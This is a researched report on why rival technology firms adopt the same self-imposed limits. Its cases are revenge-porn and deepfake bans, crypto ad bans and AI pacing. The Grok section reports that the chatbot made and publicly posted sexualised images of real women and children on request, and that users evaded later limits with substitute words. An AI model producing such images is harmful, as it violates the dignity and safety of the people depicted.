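# What triggers rapid voluntary restraint among competing technology firms

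## Why competitors would hold back without a law

Voluntary restraint is a limit that a firm puts on its own products, customers or pace of work when no law requires it. Technology companies adopt many such limits one at a time and with little notice, but occasionally several rivals adopt nearly the same limit almost at once. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition for the police within a few days of one another. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI models, and the heads of several competing companies soon backed the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

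Voluntary restraint is puzzling because when a firm drops a profitable product, many of the people who wanted it buy it from a competitor. Managers also cannot know how strictly competitors will interpret their own duties. Each firm fears limiting itself while the others don't, so it holds back less than it willingly would if it could count on them to do the same. The management scholar Ian Maitland described this problem in 1985, and *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) discusses it as a standing objection to self-regulation.

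### Two firms and a scandal

Suppose two firms offer the same controversial product and each earns $10 million a year. If both stop, each earns $9 million. If only one stops, it earns $6 million and its rival earns $13 million, so $3 million of the $4 million it gives up goes to its rival. As things stand, neither firm will stop, and neither has reason to regret it, because each earns more than it would if both stopped.

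Now a scandal breaks, and it costs every firm still offering the product an amount *c*, through departing advertisers, angry staff or lawsuits.

| | Firm B offers | Firm B stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A offers | A: 10 − *c*; B: 10 − *c* | A: 13 − *c*; B: 6 |
| Firm A stops | A: 6; B: 13 − *c* | A: 9; B: 9 |

If firm B keeps offering the product, firm A earns 10 − *c* by offering it too and 6 by stopping. If B has stopped, A earns 13 − *c* by offering it and 9 by stopping. In both cases, the advantage of offering it is 4 − *c*. When the scandal's cost, *c*, is more than 4, stopping is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Neither firm needs a promise from the other, so both can decide to stop in the same week without ever speaking.

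When attention fades and *c* falls below 4, each firm does better by returning to the product, again whatever the other does. If *c* is between 1 and 4, both end up worse off than if they had both stayed out. At a cost of 2, for instance, each earns 8 by offering the product, whereas each would have earned 9 if both had stayed out. Both return anyway because a firm that stays out alone earns 6.

Firms compete again the next year, which can help. If the cost is still 2 and both firms have stopped, a firm that goes back to the product earns 11 instead of 9 until its rival notices and goes back too. From then on, both earn 8. If the rival takes a year to respond, the returning firm gains 2 once and loses 1 in every year that follows. A firm does better to keep the ban if it values next year's profit at more than two thirds of this year's and expects its rival to go back whenever it does.

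Voluntary restraint depends heavily on how soon rivals can detect a breach. Anyone with a browser can check whether a website still runs a certain kind of advertisement, but the speed of research inside a company is much harder to see. In AI, pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In their model of two competing developers, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay before detection lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead.

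The two-firm example leaves out the harm that restraint is supposed to prevent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes it in a model of three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace that would suit all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. The sizes of these effects depend on numbers Gan assumes for illustration, but they fit the familiar pattern in which a firm that holds back alone gives up a good deal and changes less than it hoped.

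### Three explanations

We have not yet explained where the scandal's cost comes from. Researchers have offered three main explanations of why firms hold back, and each changes the example differently.

The threat of regulation is one. By this economists mean the prospect of a law or official action that firms expect to be worse for them than limiting themselves. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat a law as something consumers must pay for, because organising and lobbying take money and effort. Firms can head the law off by giving consumers enough of what they want that the remainder is no longer worth the fight. (In their data on toxic chemicals, firms cut releases more as the threat of regulation rose, with membership of conservation groups standing in for the threat.)

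Suppose the two firms face a law instead of a scandal, and it will cost each of them 5 if either is still offering the product when the legislature votes. If both stop, they keep 9 each, and if both carry on, they are left with 5 each. A firm that stops alone ends up with 1, because the law passes anyway, while its rival has 8. Each firm now wants to stop if the other stops and to carry on if the other carries on. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find in their model that when the danger of disaster is moderate, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm gains by abandoning on its own. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium, and when it is high, only pacing is.

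Video game companies regulated themselves to pre-empt a law. At a hearing in December 1993, a US senator warned the industry that Congwould police it if it could not police itself, and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a government commission on ratings. According to Cusumano and colleagues, the companies responded by jointly setting up the Entertainment Software Ratings Board, which labels games by age and can fine companies up to $1 million for misleading submissions. They presented the plan to Congress in July 1994, less than eight months after the hearing.

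If firms hold back to pre-empt a law, their restraint should cluster around hearings, bills and court dates, and it may come before customers show much concern. It should weaken when the bill dies or the legislature loses interest. Game ratings did not weaken, and nearly all games sold in the United States and Canada still carried them in 2021. But politicians kept renewing the threat of legislation, and ratings cost the industry little in sales, so the case is a weak test of that prediction.

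Shared reputation is the tendency of the public and lawmakers to blame a whole industry for one firm's failure. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare an industry's reputation to a common pasture that any one herd can ruin. Outsiders cannot easily tell careful firms from careless ones, so they punish both. Barnett and King cite an earlier study of car recalls, in which General Motors lost more market value when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did. Using chemical company share prices, they found that such spillovers grew after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984.

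A shared reputation makes firms want a common rule but does little to make any of them stop first. If, in the example, the scandal costs each firm offering the product 2, and each of those firms also costs its rival 3 in tarnished reputation, both earn 5 by carrying on and 9 by stopping together. That is a much stronger reason for joint restraint than before, but it doesn't change either firm's own choice. A firm loses the 3 caused by its rival whether or not it stops, so its own cost from the scandal must still exceed 4 before stopping pays.

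This explanation predicts that after an accident at any firm in the industry, even blameless firms will hold back, probably through a joint code. Such codes take time to develop, and the chemical industry's came about five years after the Bhopal accident. When rivals act within days, something else must be speeding them up. The explanation also predicts that restraint will loosen as alarm fades or as outsiders learn to tell one firm from another, and tighten again after a new accident.

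The third explanation is imitation. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sort the many theories of business copying into two groups. In the first, firms follow a competitor they think has better information, and in the second, they copy a rival to keep level with it, whatever they think of its judgement.

Information matters because the 6 and the 13 in the example are guesses until one firm stops. Suppose the first major firm to adopt the restraint finds its customers more loyal than either firm expected, so that it keeps 8 and its rival rises only to 11. By showing that the step is safe, it lowers the threshold from 4 to 2, and a scandal that was too mild to move the second firm last week is now enough to make it stop.

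Imitation should therefore produce a long wait for the first firm to hold back, after which others follow quickly. That firm's size and standing should matter a great deal, perhaps more than the size of the scandal. Reversal should spread in the same way, because once one firm returns to the product and suffers no harm, the others learn that returning is safe.

One event can trigger all three motives, and companies' own accounts of why they acted are weak evidence, since acting on principle sounds better than copying a rival. Timing is harder to misrepresent. A ban that comes the day before a hearing suggests pre-emption, and one that comes hours after a larger rival's ban suggests imitation, though neither is proof.

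### Agreement and parallel decisions

Competing firms may adopt the same limit by open agreement, or each may decide alone after watching the others. The difference affects how long the limit lasts. An agreement can include monitoring and penalties, as the games industry's did. When firms decide separately, no one enforces the limit, and any firm can drop it without breaking a promise to the others.

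American antitrust law gives firms a reason to prefer parallel decisions to agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concludes that an AI laboratory that pauses development alone, with no express or implied agreement, probably breaks no law, whereas a pact between rivals to pause risks condemnation as a restriction of output. Guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission also separates a firm's independent refusal to offer a service from a refusal that competitors have agreed on. Firms therefore have good reason to avoid any contact that might look like a pact, and outsiders can seldom be certain that no such contact took place. The workable test uses public evidence, counting a signed joint text or a common body as an agreement and similar announcements without either as parallel decisions.

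### Measuring the cases

The evidence comes from seven cases, from the 2015 bans on sexual images to the September 2026 calls to slow AI development. Comparing them requires the same few facts about each.

The count of days starts at the trigger, the dated public event after which the first firm acted, such as a news report, death, lawsuit or accident. It ends when the last mover, the last major firm to join, adopts the restraint. The days between the first mover and the last measure how fast the restraint spread, separately from how long the industry took to react at all. A holdout is a major competitor that declines the restraint, or drops it while others keep it. Holdouts have no adoption date, so they do not lengthen the count. A wave of adoption that took three days is therefore less impressive if the market leader held out.

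The next factor is the cost to the firm, which is often the hardest figure to find because companies rarely publish the revenue from a product they are abandoning. Cusumano and colleagues contrast film and game ratings, which did little harm to sales, with limits on cigarette advertising, which hurt sales directly and which the tobacco industry resisted for years. When firms quickly agree to give up something nearly worthless, that is little evidence of what they would do if the restraint were expensive.

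Displacement occurs when a banned activity moves to firms or sites that did not join the ban. In the two-firm example, it is the 3 that passes to the rival. The amount of displacement determines whether a ban reduced the activity or only moved it.

How long a restraint lasts has to be judged separately for the written rule and for its enforcement, because enforcement can change while the rule stays the same. Hollywood's film studios' association adopted a strict production code in 1930 but enforced it loosely, as Cusumano and colleagues recount. Years later, after a Catholic organisation threatened boycotts, the association introduced fines of $25,000. Enforcement can also weaken, as when a company leaves a ban on its website but stops paying the people who apply it.

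### Why failures belong in the comparison

Famous joint bans alone would be a poor guide to what causes joint bans. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed this problem in political science, where researchers tried to explain an outcome by studying only places where it had occurred. When Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, the conclusions changed each time.

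Looking only at cases where rivals acted together can give a misleading picture of what made them act. Suppose seven out of a hundred technology scandals led rivals to agree on a joint ban. Someone who studied only those seven would find a scandal behind every ban and might conclude that scandals produce bans, even though the other 93 led to none. Cusumano and colleagues judge that self-regulation works best alongside a credible threat of government action, but they acknowledge that their examples are few and not a random sample. Every pre-internet industry they chose had faced such a threat, so those examples offer no comparison with industries that regulated themselves without one.

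Barnett and King warn against a related mistake, inferring why an institution arose from what it is good for. They avoided it by measuring the harm that firms did to one another both before and after the chemical industry adopted its code. Data that good seldom exist for technology companies, but one can still add failures to the set of cases: triggers after which rivals did not act together, first movers whom nobody followed, and restraints that did not last. Even then the set is small and hand-picked, so it can refute the claim that a given trigger always works but cannot show how often one does.

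## Sexual images without consent: the bans of 2015 and 2018, and Grok in 2026

The oldest of the seven cases concerns sexual pictures and videos that circulate without the consent of the person they show. Newspapers usually call them revenge porn because former partners post many of them, but hackers and extortionists post them too. Between February and July 2015, five large companies banned such images or began removing them on request. Early in 2018, several platforms extended the ban to deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. No company has published what it earned from this material, but the sums were probably trivial, so these firms had unusually little to lose by acting. By January 2026, X, which had adopted its ban when it was still called Twitter, was running a tool, Grok, that made such images for its users.

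### Five companies in 2015

American officials were already pursuing the people who posted these images and the websites that specialised in them. California outlawed posting revenge porn in 2013, according to AFP's *Twitter latest to ban 'revenge porn'* (2015). The Federal Trade Commission ordered one specialist site to shut, according to *Reddit privacy policy bans involuntary pornography*, from the privacy association IAPP. In 2015 a court sentenced Kevin Bollaert, who ran another such site, to eight years in prison and ten of supervised release. That February, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, formed a task force of technology companies, victims' advocates and law enforcement, according to her office's *Cyber Exploitation Fact Sheet*.

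None of this required general platforms such as Reddit or Twitter to ban anything. Prosecutors targeted uploaders and the operators of dedicated sites, and federal law shielded platforms from most liability for what their users posted.

In 2014 hackers stole nude photographs of the actress Jennifer Lawrence and other celebrities. The pictures soon spread on Twitter and Reddit, embarrassing both platforms. Reddit closed the subreddit, or user-run forum, devoted to the stolen pictures but offered no remedy to people who were not famous.

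Reddit was also the first to adopt a general ban, and four more companies followed. On 24 February 2015, about six months after the theft, its executives announced a ban on nude or sexual images posted without the subject's permission, as the Associated Press reported in *Reddit cracks down on posting nude pics* (2015). Until then Reddit had mostly let its forums police themselves. In the announcement, the executives admitted that the company had "missed a chance to be a leader" on privacy, which TNW, a technology news site, quoted in *Reddit finally bans stolen pornography, after years on the fence* (2015).

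| Company | Announced in 2015 | What it undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 24 February | To ban the images from 10 March and remove them when the subject writes in |
| Twitter | 11 March | To ban intimate images "taken or distributed" without consent |
| Facebook | 15 March | To ban them explicitly, with staff reviewing victims' reports |
| Google | 19 June | To drop them from search results on request |
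| Microsoft | 22 July | To drop them from Bing's results, and block them on OneDrive and Xbox Live, on request |

Twitter banned revenge porn in March 2015, a month after a memo leaked in which its chief executive, Dick Costolo, admitted that the company was bad at dealing with abuse (Rayman, 2015, *Twitter bans 'revenge porn'*). Facebook gave up almost nothing with its own ban, because it already prohibited nudity and most of what its new rule named had been against its rules for years (Business Insider, *Facebook has banned revenge porn*).

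The change was a bigger departure for Google, because it held that its search engine should reflect the whole web. In his announcement, *"Revenge porn" and Search* (2015), Amit Singhal, who ran the search business, called the change narrow and likened it to Google's removal of bank account numbers. Campaigners had specifically asked for this step. In *Why Google joined fight against revenge porn*, The Christian Science Monitor quoted the law professor Danielle Citron as saying that victims most wanted the pictures out of the search results that employers and clients see. She also thought that the public had come to understand the harm only in the previous six months.

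It is hard to say how much of this came from officials and how much from competitors. The published list of participants in Harris's group includes Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft but not Reddit, so Reddit, which moved first, seems to have acted outside the group. The other four acted after the group had formed, but also after Reddit had shown that a ban provoked no great revolt among users. CNNMoney's *Google bans revenge porn* (2015) reported that lawmakers and activists were pressing the industry, and that companies hoped to handle the problem on their own terms before new laws arrived. The bans did not prevent those laws, which 48 American states had passed in some form by 2023, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The laws probably did the platforms little harm, since the early ones mainly affected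 the people who posted the images.

The three social networks acted within 19 days of one another. The search companies took much longer. Microsoft was the last to act, 148 days after Reddit and about eleven months after the theft of the photographs.

The policies took little work to run. Microsoft (2016) reported that it received 537 requests in its policy's first six months, a tiny workload for a company of its size. It accepted 338 and turned down most of the others because they did not concern such images. Victims had to find the picture, work out the address of the page that held it and fill in a form, so the workload depended on how persistent they were.

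### From Motherboard's first report to Reddit's ban

The 2015 rules dealt with real photographs. Whether they also covered fabricated ones became urgent on 11 December 2017, when Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published a report by Samantha Cole (2017), which a research society reposted as *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns*. Cole had found a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who had used a home computer and free software to paste the face of the actress Gal Gadot into a pornographic video. His admirers soon set up a forum, r/deepfakes, to make more.

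For more than six weeks the large platforms took no visible action. In January another Reddit user released FakeApp, a program that let people with no training in computing make the same kind of video. In its second report, on 24 January, Motherboard reported that production had "exploded", that thousands of people were taking part, and that the program's author was promising a one-button version, according to *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018) on Sophos News, the security company's news site. The next day r/deepfakes had 15,000 members, as TNW wrote in *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018).

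On Friday 26 January, a Business Insider reporter asked the chat service Discord about a group on its servers where about 150 people were logged in, trading videos and the pictures needed to make them. Discord closed the group shortly afterwards, citing its existing rule against non-consensual pornography (*Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos*, Business Insider).

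By Wednesday 31 January, users had noticed their clips vanishing from Gfycat, a site that hosts short looping videos, and the company confirmed that it was deleting them. Gfycat had no rule on revenge porn and relied on a clause in its terms of service that let it remove anything "objectionable", as Gizmodo explained in *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun*.

On Tuesday 6 February the pornography site Pornhub told Motherboard that it regarded deepfakes as non-consensual and that its terms of service already excluded them. Within a day, Twitter suspended an account called @mydeepfakes, hours after a Motherboard reporter asked about it, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's policy on intimate media. In 2015 that policy had covered images "taken or distributed" without consent, but by then it read "produced or distributed", which fitted fabricated videos much better. Vice noted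 that Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub had also acted within hours of first being told about the practice, while Reddit had ignored Motherboard's requests for comment for 12 days.

Reddit closed r/deepfakes at about 1 p.m. New York time on Wednesday 7 February 2018. The forum had nearly 90,000 subscribers, Vice reported in *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Reddit split an older rule in two and extended the part on involuntary pornography to "depictions that have been faked", as quoted in Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*. It also shut r/CelebFakes and similar forums, where users had shared photographs doctored by hand for years.

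The first and last companies to act did so 12 days apart, and the last acted 14 days after Motherboard's second report. Counting from the December report gives 58 days, but no major platform is known to have acted until FakeApp had made the technique available to ordinary users and journalists had begun writing to companies one at a time.

Those letters seem to have determined how quickly the companies acted. Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter each acted soon after an enquiry, and each enforced a rule or clause it already had. The simplest explanation is that each platform had almost nothing to lose by acting and faced bad press the next morning if it did not. In terms of the two-firm example, the threshold for stopping was close to zero. Fear of a new law is a poor explanation, since the law professor Eric Goldman was telling reporters at the time that no single statute covered fake pornographic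 videos and that removing them might even raise free-speech problems. Imitation fits a little better, since every new story listed the companies that had already acted. But firms that copy usually copy someone large or well informed, and this wave began at a small chat service, while the site at the centre of the affair joined last.

Reddit had a little more at stake, but 90,000 subscribers were well under a thousandth of the 160 million users it had reported in 2015, so lost traffic cannot have been a large concern. Reddit never explained the delay. Its old rule was arguably unclear, because the naked body in a deepfake belongs to a performer who agreed to appear, and most of the videos were only linked from Reddit and hosted elsewhere. Read strictly, the rule would also have covered forums that Reddit had tolerated for years. On the morning of the ban, TNW's *Twitter, Pornhub and other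 platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) described Reddit as one of the largest sites that had not yet acted. *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018), from the German broadcaster DW, reported complaints from some users that Reddit had acted because of the attention and not on moral grounds.

Membership of r/deepfakes grew about sixfold between 25 January and 7 February, no doubt helped by the coverage, so the ban dispersed a far larger community than it would have two weeks earlier.

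### After the bans

The written rules lasted, but enforcement was weak from the start. In April 2018, two months after Pornhub's promise, a BuzzFeed reporter searched the site for "deepfake" and easily found more than 70 videos, according to TNW's *Pornhub promised to ban 'deepfakes' videos. And it failed miserably* (2018). *Artificial Intelligence Is Now Fighting Fake Porn* (2018) reports that most platforms relied on blocked keywords and user complaints. Gfycat, which said it could detect the videos automatically, was an exception. Keyword filters catch only videos that uploaders label honestly, and the people who watch these videos seldom object to them.

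Years later the same gap remained at X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes, in its review of earlier research, a 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues. X removed no images within three weeks when they were reported as non-consensual sexual images, but removed them quickly when they were reported as copyright violations. X could evidently act quickly when the law penalised delay, as copyright law did. In 2024 its own rule on intimate images had no such legal backing.

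On the day of Reddit's ban, deepfake makers were already opening new Discord channels and websites, and some had suggested moving to the Russian social networks VK and OK. MrDeepFakes grew up after Reddit closed r/deepfakes and became one of the largest hubs for such videos. Researchers later counted 48,734 posts containing media on the site, from 1,880 contributors. By January 2019 the targets included ordinary women as well as celebrities, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019).

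The technology also became a business. "Nudify" services take a photograph of a clothed person and return a fake nude within minutes. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 200 of these services, more than 50 websites dedicated to deepfake pornography, and over 1,700 sellers who make videos to order. These figures show that the 2018 bans left room for an industry. They count suppliers, so they cannot show how many images exist or how many would have existed had the platforms done nothing.

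That industry depended on companies that had adopted bans or had reputations to protect. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, GitHub hosted the code, Google listed deepfake services at the top of its search results, and Mastercard and Visa let the sellers take payment. A firm could keep its promise about what users posted on its own pages while still providing services to the sites those users had moved to.

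Other makers could download image generators and adapt them without using a service. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 810 variants of the Stable Diffusion image generator that explicitly targeted identifiable people, 7.3 per cent of those in its sample. All but 11 came from one of the two platforms it examined. It found fewer variants with openly sexual titles and suggested that makers may hide a model's purpose to stay within a platform's terms of service. If so, those terms changed how makers labelled their models more than how people used them.

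Civitai, a site for sharing such models, let users offer rewards for the ones they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 reward requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Only 24 of these 320 requests were in the sexually explicit category, though a buyer can later use a model of someone's face to make other pictures.

In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, as the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Payment companies have more power over a site than its competitors do, because a site that can't take card payments loses income at once. That power has limits, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency when mainstream processors withdrew. In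 August 2025, 47 state attorneys general called on search engines and payment companies to do more to stop the spread of nonconsensual deepfake imagery, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's office announced in *AG Campbell Urges Tech Companies To Stop The Spread Of Deepfake Nonconsensual* (2025).

### MrDeepFakes and the Take It Down Act

Congress had let earlier bills on intimate images fail in 2023 and 2024. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated images. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. On 5 May MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The provider's name and reasons are not public, so the timing suggests a link to the Act but doesn't establish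 one. The Act became law on 19 May.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what happened next on three other websites that host such material, the anonymous forum 4chan and two large sites they chose not to name. They collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025. For each site, they used the weekly volume of other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the vote and the closure, then compared that estimate with actual posting. If the two events had suppressed deepfakes, posting would have fallen below the estimate and stayed there.

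Activity did not fall on any of the three sites. Posts and requests for deepfakes rose above the estimate. In some cases the number of new contributors did too, and the growth lasted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the sites were taking material down. They conclude that closing the largest hub mainly moved activity elsewhere.

Their evidence is strongest against a decline in deepfakes and weaker on where the extra posts came from, because nobody followed individual users between sites. The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the method cannot separate their effects. On one of the unnamed sites, posting began to rise before either event, which suggests that something else also contributed. Better tools could have increased deepfakes everywhere in 2025 while other pornography stayed level, and the calculation would then have counted that growth as an effect of the two events.

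The study ended before the Act's rules for platforms took effect. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Removal on request is therefore no longer voluntary in the United States. The Act keeps the basic design of the 2015 policies, in which the victim finds the image and reports it, and adds a deadline and a penalty. It requires little change from companies that already honoured such requests and far more from the sites that took in the displaced users, which are also the least likely to comply unless forced.

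The early enforcement of Britain's Online Safety Act gives some idea of what compelling platforms by law involves. The act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their users will see illegal material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began enforcing it in March 2025 and has since sent formal demands for information to 4chan and to one of the unnamed sites in the study.

### Grok on X

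The 2015 and 2018 bans rested on the assumption that users made the images and platforms only hosted them. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made images itself. It had been part of X since December 2024, and anyone could summon it in a public conversation by mentioning its name. In December 2025 xAI enabled it to edit pictures. Users began replying to photographs of women with instructions to put the women in bikinis or take off their clothes, and Grok posted the results in the same thread.

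Fontana and colleagues explain how Grok differed from a nudify app. Someone who wanted a fake nude used to have to find a tool and a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and then find somewhere to publish it. Each step took effort, and the gap between making the image and publishing it gave people a chance to stop. On X, the photograph was usually there already, and Grok generated the image on request and posted it publicly in its reply.

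The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that X's users generated millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, in the weeks after the launch. That is a far higher rate than any measured on the specialist sites, but the categories differ, because the estimate covers all sexualised images, many of which showed people in underwear or swimwear.

X limited the tool in stages. On 9 January 2026 it restricted Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for subscribers as well, and that it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. The paywall attracted particular criticism. Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents, argued that it turned the feature into a source of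 income without dealing with the danger, and also found that users got past the safeguards with substitute words. (Fontana and colleagues summarise the audit.)

Governments acted during the same period. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, the day X imposed its broader limit. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on 26 January. Republican and Democratic state attorneys general also sent xAI a demand letter, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office counts among its actions against technology companies.

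Other companies put much less visible pressure on X. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies kept them. Removal would have been the closest equivalent to how payment processors treated Civitai, and it would have harmed X because most people use it on a phone.

Rival chatbot makers could not start a wave of new bans like that of 2018, because rules against such images were already standard. They also had reason to keep quiet. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on 4chan, lists both Meta's AI tool and Grok among the general-purpose services that users there linked to. Rivals also had less urgent need to defend a shared reputation than chemical companies did after Bhopal, because the public could see which company's name was on the images.

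So regulators influenced the limits on Grok more than competing firms did. The first limit, on 9 January, came before any country had blocked the service, and press criticism may explain it as well as official pressure does. The broader limit came after two national blocks and Ofcom's investigation, and X explicitly tied its promise to block images to where they were illegal. In February 2018, the same platform had suspended the deepfake account @mydeepfakes within hours of a reporter's question. This time, about three weeks passed between the launch of the editing tool and the broader limit. X was probably slower because restricting Grok meant weakening a new product that it was using to sell subscriptions, whereas in 2018 it gave up only one account.

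The limits did not end the abuse. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues sampled about two million public conversations with Grok. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could retrieve and analyse the images in 50,041. Using an AI model and human checkers, they estimated that Grok had sexualised a real person in about 3 per cent of these, or roughly 1,500 conversations. That is about 40 a day in a sample covering only part of Grok's traffic, and the problem persisted throughout the period.

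Users had asked for more revealing clothing or poses in 60 per cent of these cases, and for clothes to be removed or for more nudity in 42 per cent. X had said in January that it had blocked edits of this kind. Of the people targeted, four in five appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. Grok may still have produced far fewer such images than in early January, but the campaigners' estimate and the later sample measured different things, and nobody has published a count that covers both periods. The sample may also have missed some abuse, because the researchers could not retrieve pictures that X or its users had already deleted.

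## Cryptocurrency advertising in 2018

Facebook, Google and Twitter sell advertising, whereas fake pornography earned the platforms almost nothing. In the first five months of 2018, those three companies, Snap and Microsoft adopted full or partial bans on cryptocurrency advertising, although no law required them to. Facebook began readmitting some of these advertisers in June, when Google's and Microsoft's bans were due to take effect.

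The bans followed a boom in cryptocurrencies. Fortune (2018) reported that Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, rose to almost $20,000 in late 2017 and then fell to well below $10,000. Start-ups had raised money during the boom through initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which a company sells the public digital coins it has just created. Some of these start-ups had no real business. In January 2018 Jay Clayton, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said he had put his staff on "high alert" for offerings that flouted the spirit of securities law, according to the law firm Ifrah Law.

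Regulators already knew many cryptocurrency sellers from the trade in binary options. A binary option is a bet on the movement of a share price or index that pays either a fixed sum or nothing. An industry based largely in Israel sold these bets through rigged websites and took in an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion a year at its height. Israel outlawed the trade in October 2017, and some of the sellers moved on to cryptocurrency, according to The Times of Israel's *Facebook bans ads for binary options, cryptocurrencies and ICOs*. Canada's securities regulators had been urging social media companies to remove binary options ads since March 2017 and later extended the request to cryptocurrencies and coin offerings, according to CFJC Today's *Regulator seeks Google ban on ads for binary options, cryptocurrencies and ICOs* (2018).

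### Five bans in fifteen weeks

| Company | Announced in 2018 | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 30 January | Ads for binary options, coin offerings and cryptocurrency |
| Google | 14 March, in force from June | Ads for binary options and nearly everything to do with cryptocurrency, including exchanges, wallets and trading advice |
| Snap | 19 March, in force since early February | Ads for coin offerings only |
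| Twitter | 26 March, in force from 27 March | Ads for coin offerings and token sales, and for most exchanges and wallets |
| Microsoft | 14 May, enforced from late June | Ads on Bing for cryptocurrency and unregulated binary options |

The companies all gave fraud as the reason. Rob Leathern, the Facebook manager who announced the first ban, wrote that the products it covered were "frequently associated with misleading or deceptive promotional practices". Google's Scott Spencer said the company had "seen enough consumer harm or potential for consumer harm" to be extremely cautious (TechRadar, 2018). A Twitter spokesperson said coin offerings were "often associated with deception and fraud" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Twitter joins Facebook, Google in banning crypto sale ads*). Microsoft attributed the risk to cryptocurrency being "not regulated" (*Bing Ads to disallow cryptocurrency advertising*,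 2018).

The trigger for Facebook's ban on cryptocurrency advertising is hard to identify. The closest public event came in the same week as the announcement, when the SEC disclosed a court order freezing the assets of AriseBank, a Texas company that claimed to have raised $600 million for its coin with the help of celebrities such as the boxer Evander Holyfield. But a worldwide advertising policy probably takes longer than a few days to write, and officials had been pressing Facebook in private for months. Jason Roy, who chaired the Canadian regulators' task force on binary options, told The Times of Israel that the ban came out of talks that he and the FBI had held with Facebook and Google, but he was not sure what had finally decided the matter.

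Google also faced public pressure, with Roy's task force calling on it on 7 February to follow Facebook. In early March, news broke that the SEC had issued dozens of subpoenas over coin offerings, and on 7 March the agency warned that some online trading platforms appeared to be operating illegally. The law firm Davis Polk (2018) suggested that web platforms might have had this climate in mind. Google announced its ban a week after the SEC's warning.

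Official pressure explains the first two bans better than it explains Twitter's. *Twitter to Ban Many Cryptocurrency Ads* (Morris, 2018) notes that Sky News reported Twitter's plan on 18 March, four days after Google's announcement. By then the two largest sellers of web advertising had stopped accepting cryptocurrency advertisers, and Twitter risked attracting them. Snap had applied a narrower ban since early February without announcing it, and confirmed it only when the news site Cheddar reported on the subject. Six weeks of silence make it unlikely that Snap wanted credit from lawmakers.

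Twitter banned cryptocurrency ads 55 days after Facebook did, and Microsoft followed 104 days after Facebook. In February 2018, by contrast, Twitter suspended a deepfake account within hours of a reporter's question. The obvious difference is that cryptocurrency advertisers were paying the companies, though no company published how much.

A former advertising buyer for the binary options industry estimated, in The Times of Israel, that Facebook supplied 15 to 20 per cent of the paid clicks reaching binary options sites and fraudulent cryptocurrency sites, and that Google supplied the majority. By his estimate, Facebook, which moved first, had less of this business to lose than Google, which followed. Even Google's loss was probably small beside its total advertising revenue, which was about $95 billion in 2017. If binary options firms had spent a tenth of their peak takings on Google ads,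 Google would have received between $500 million and $1 billion a year from them. The tenth is a guess, and cryptocurrency sellers would add to the sum, but the ban would have to have cost Google several times as much before investors noticed.

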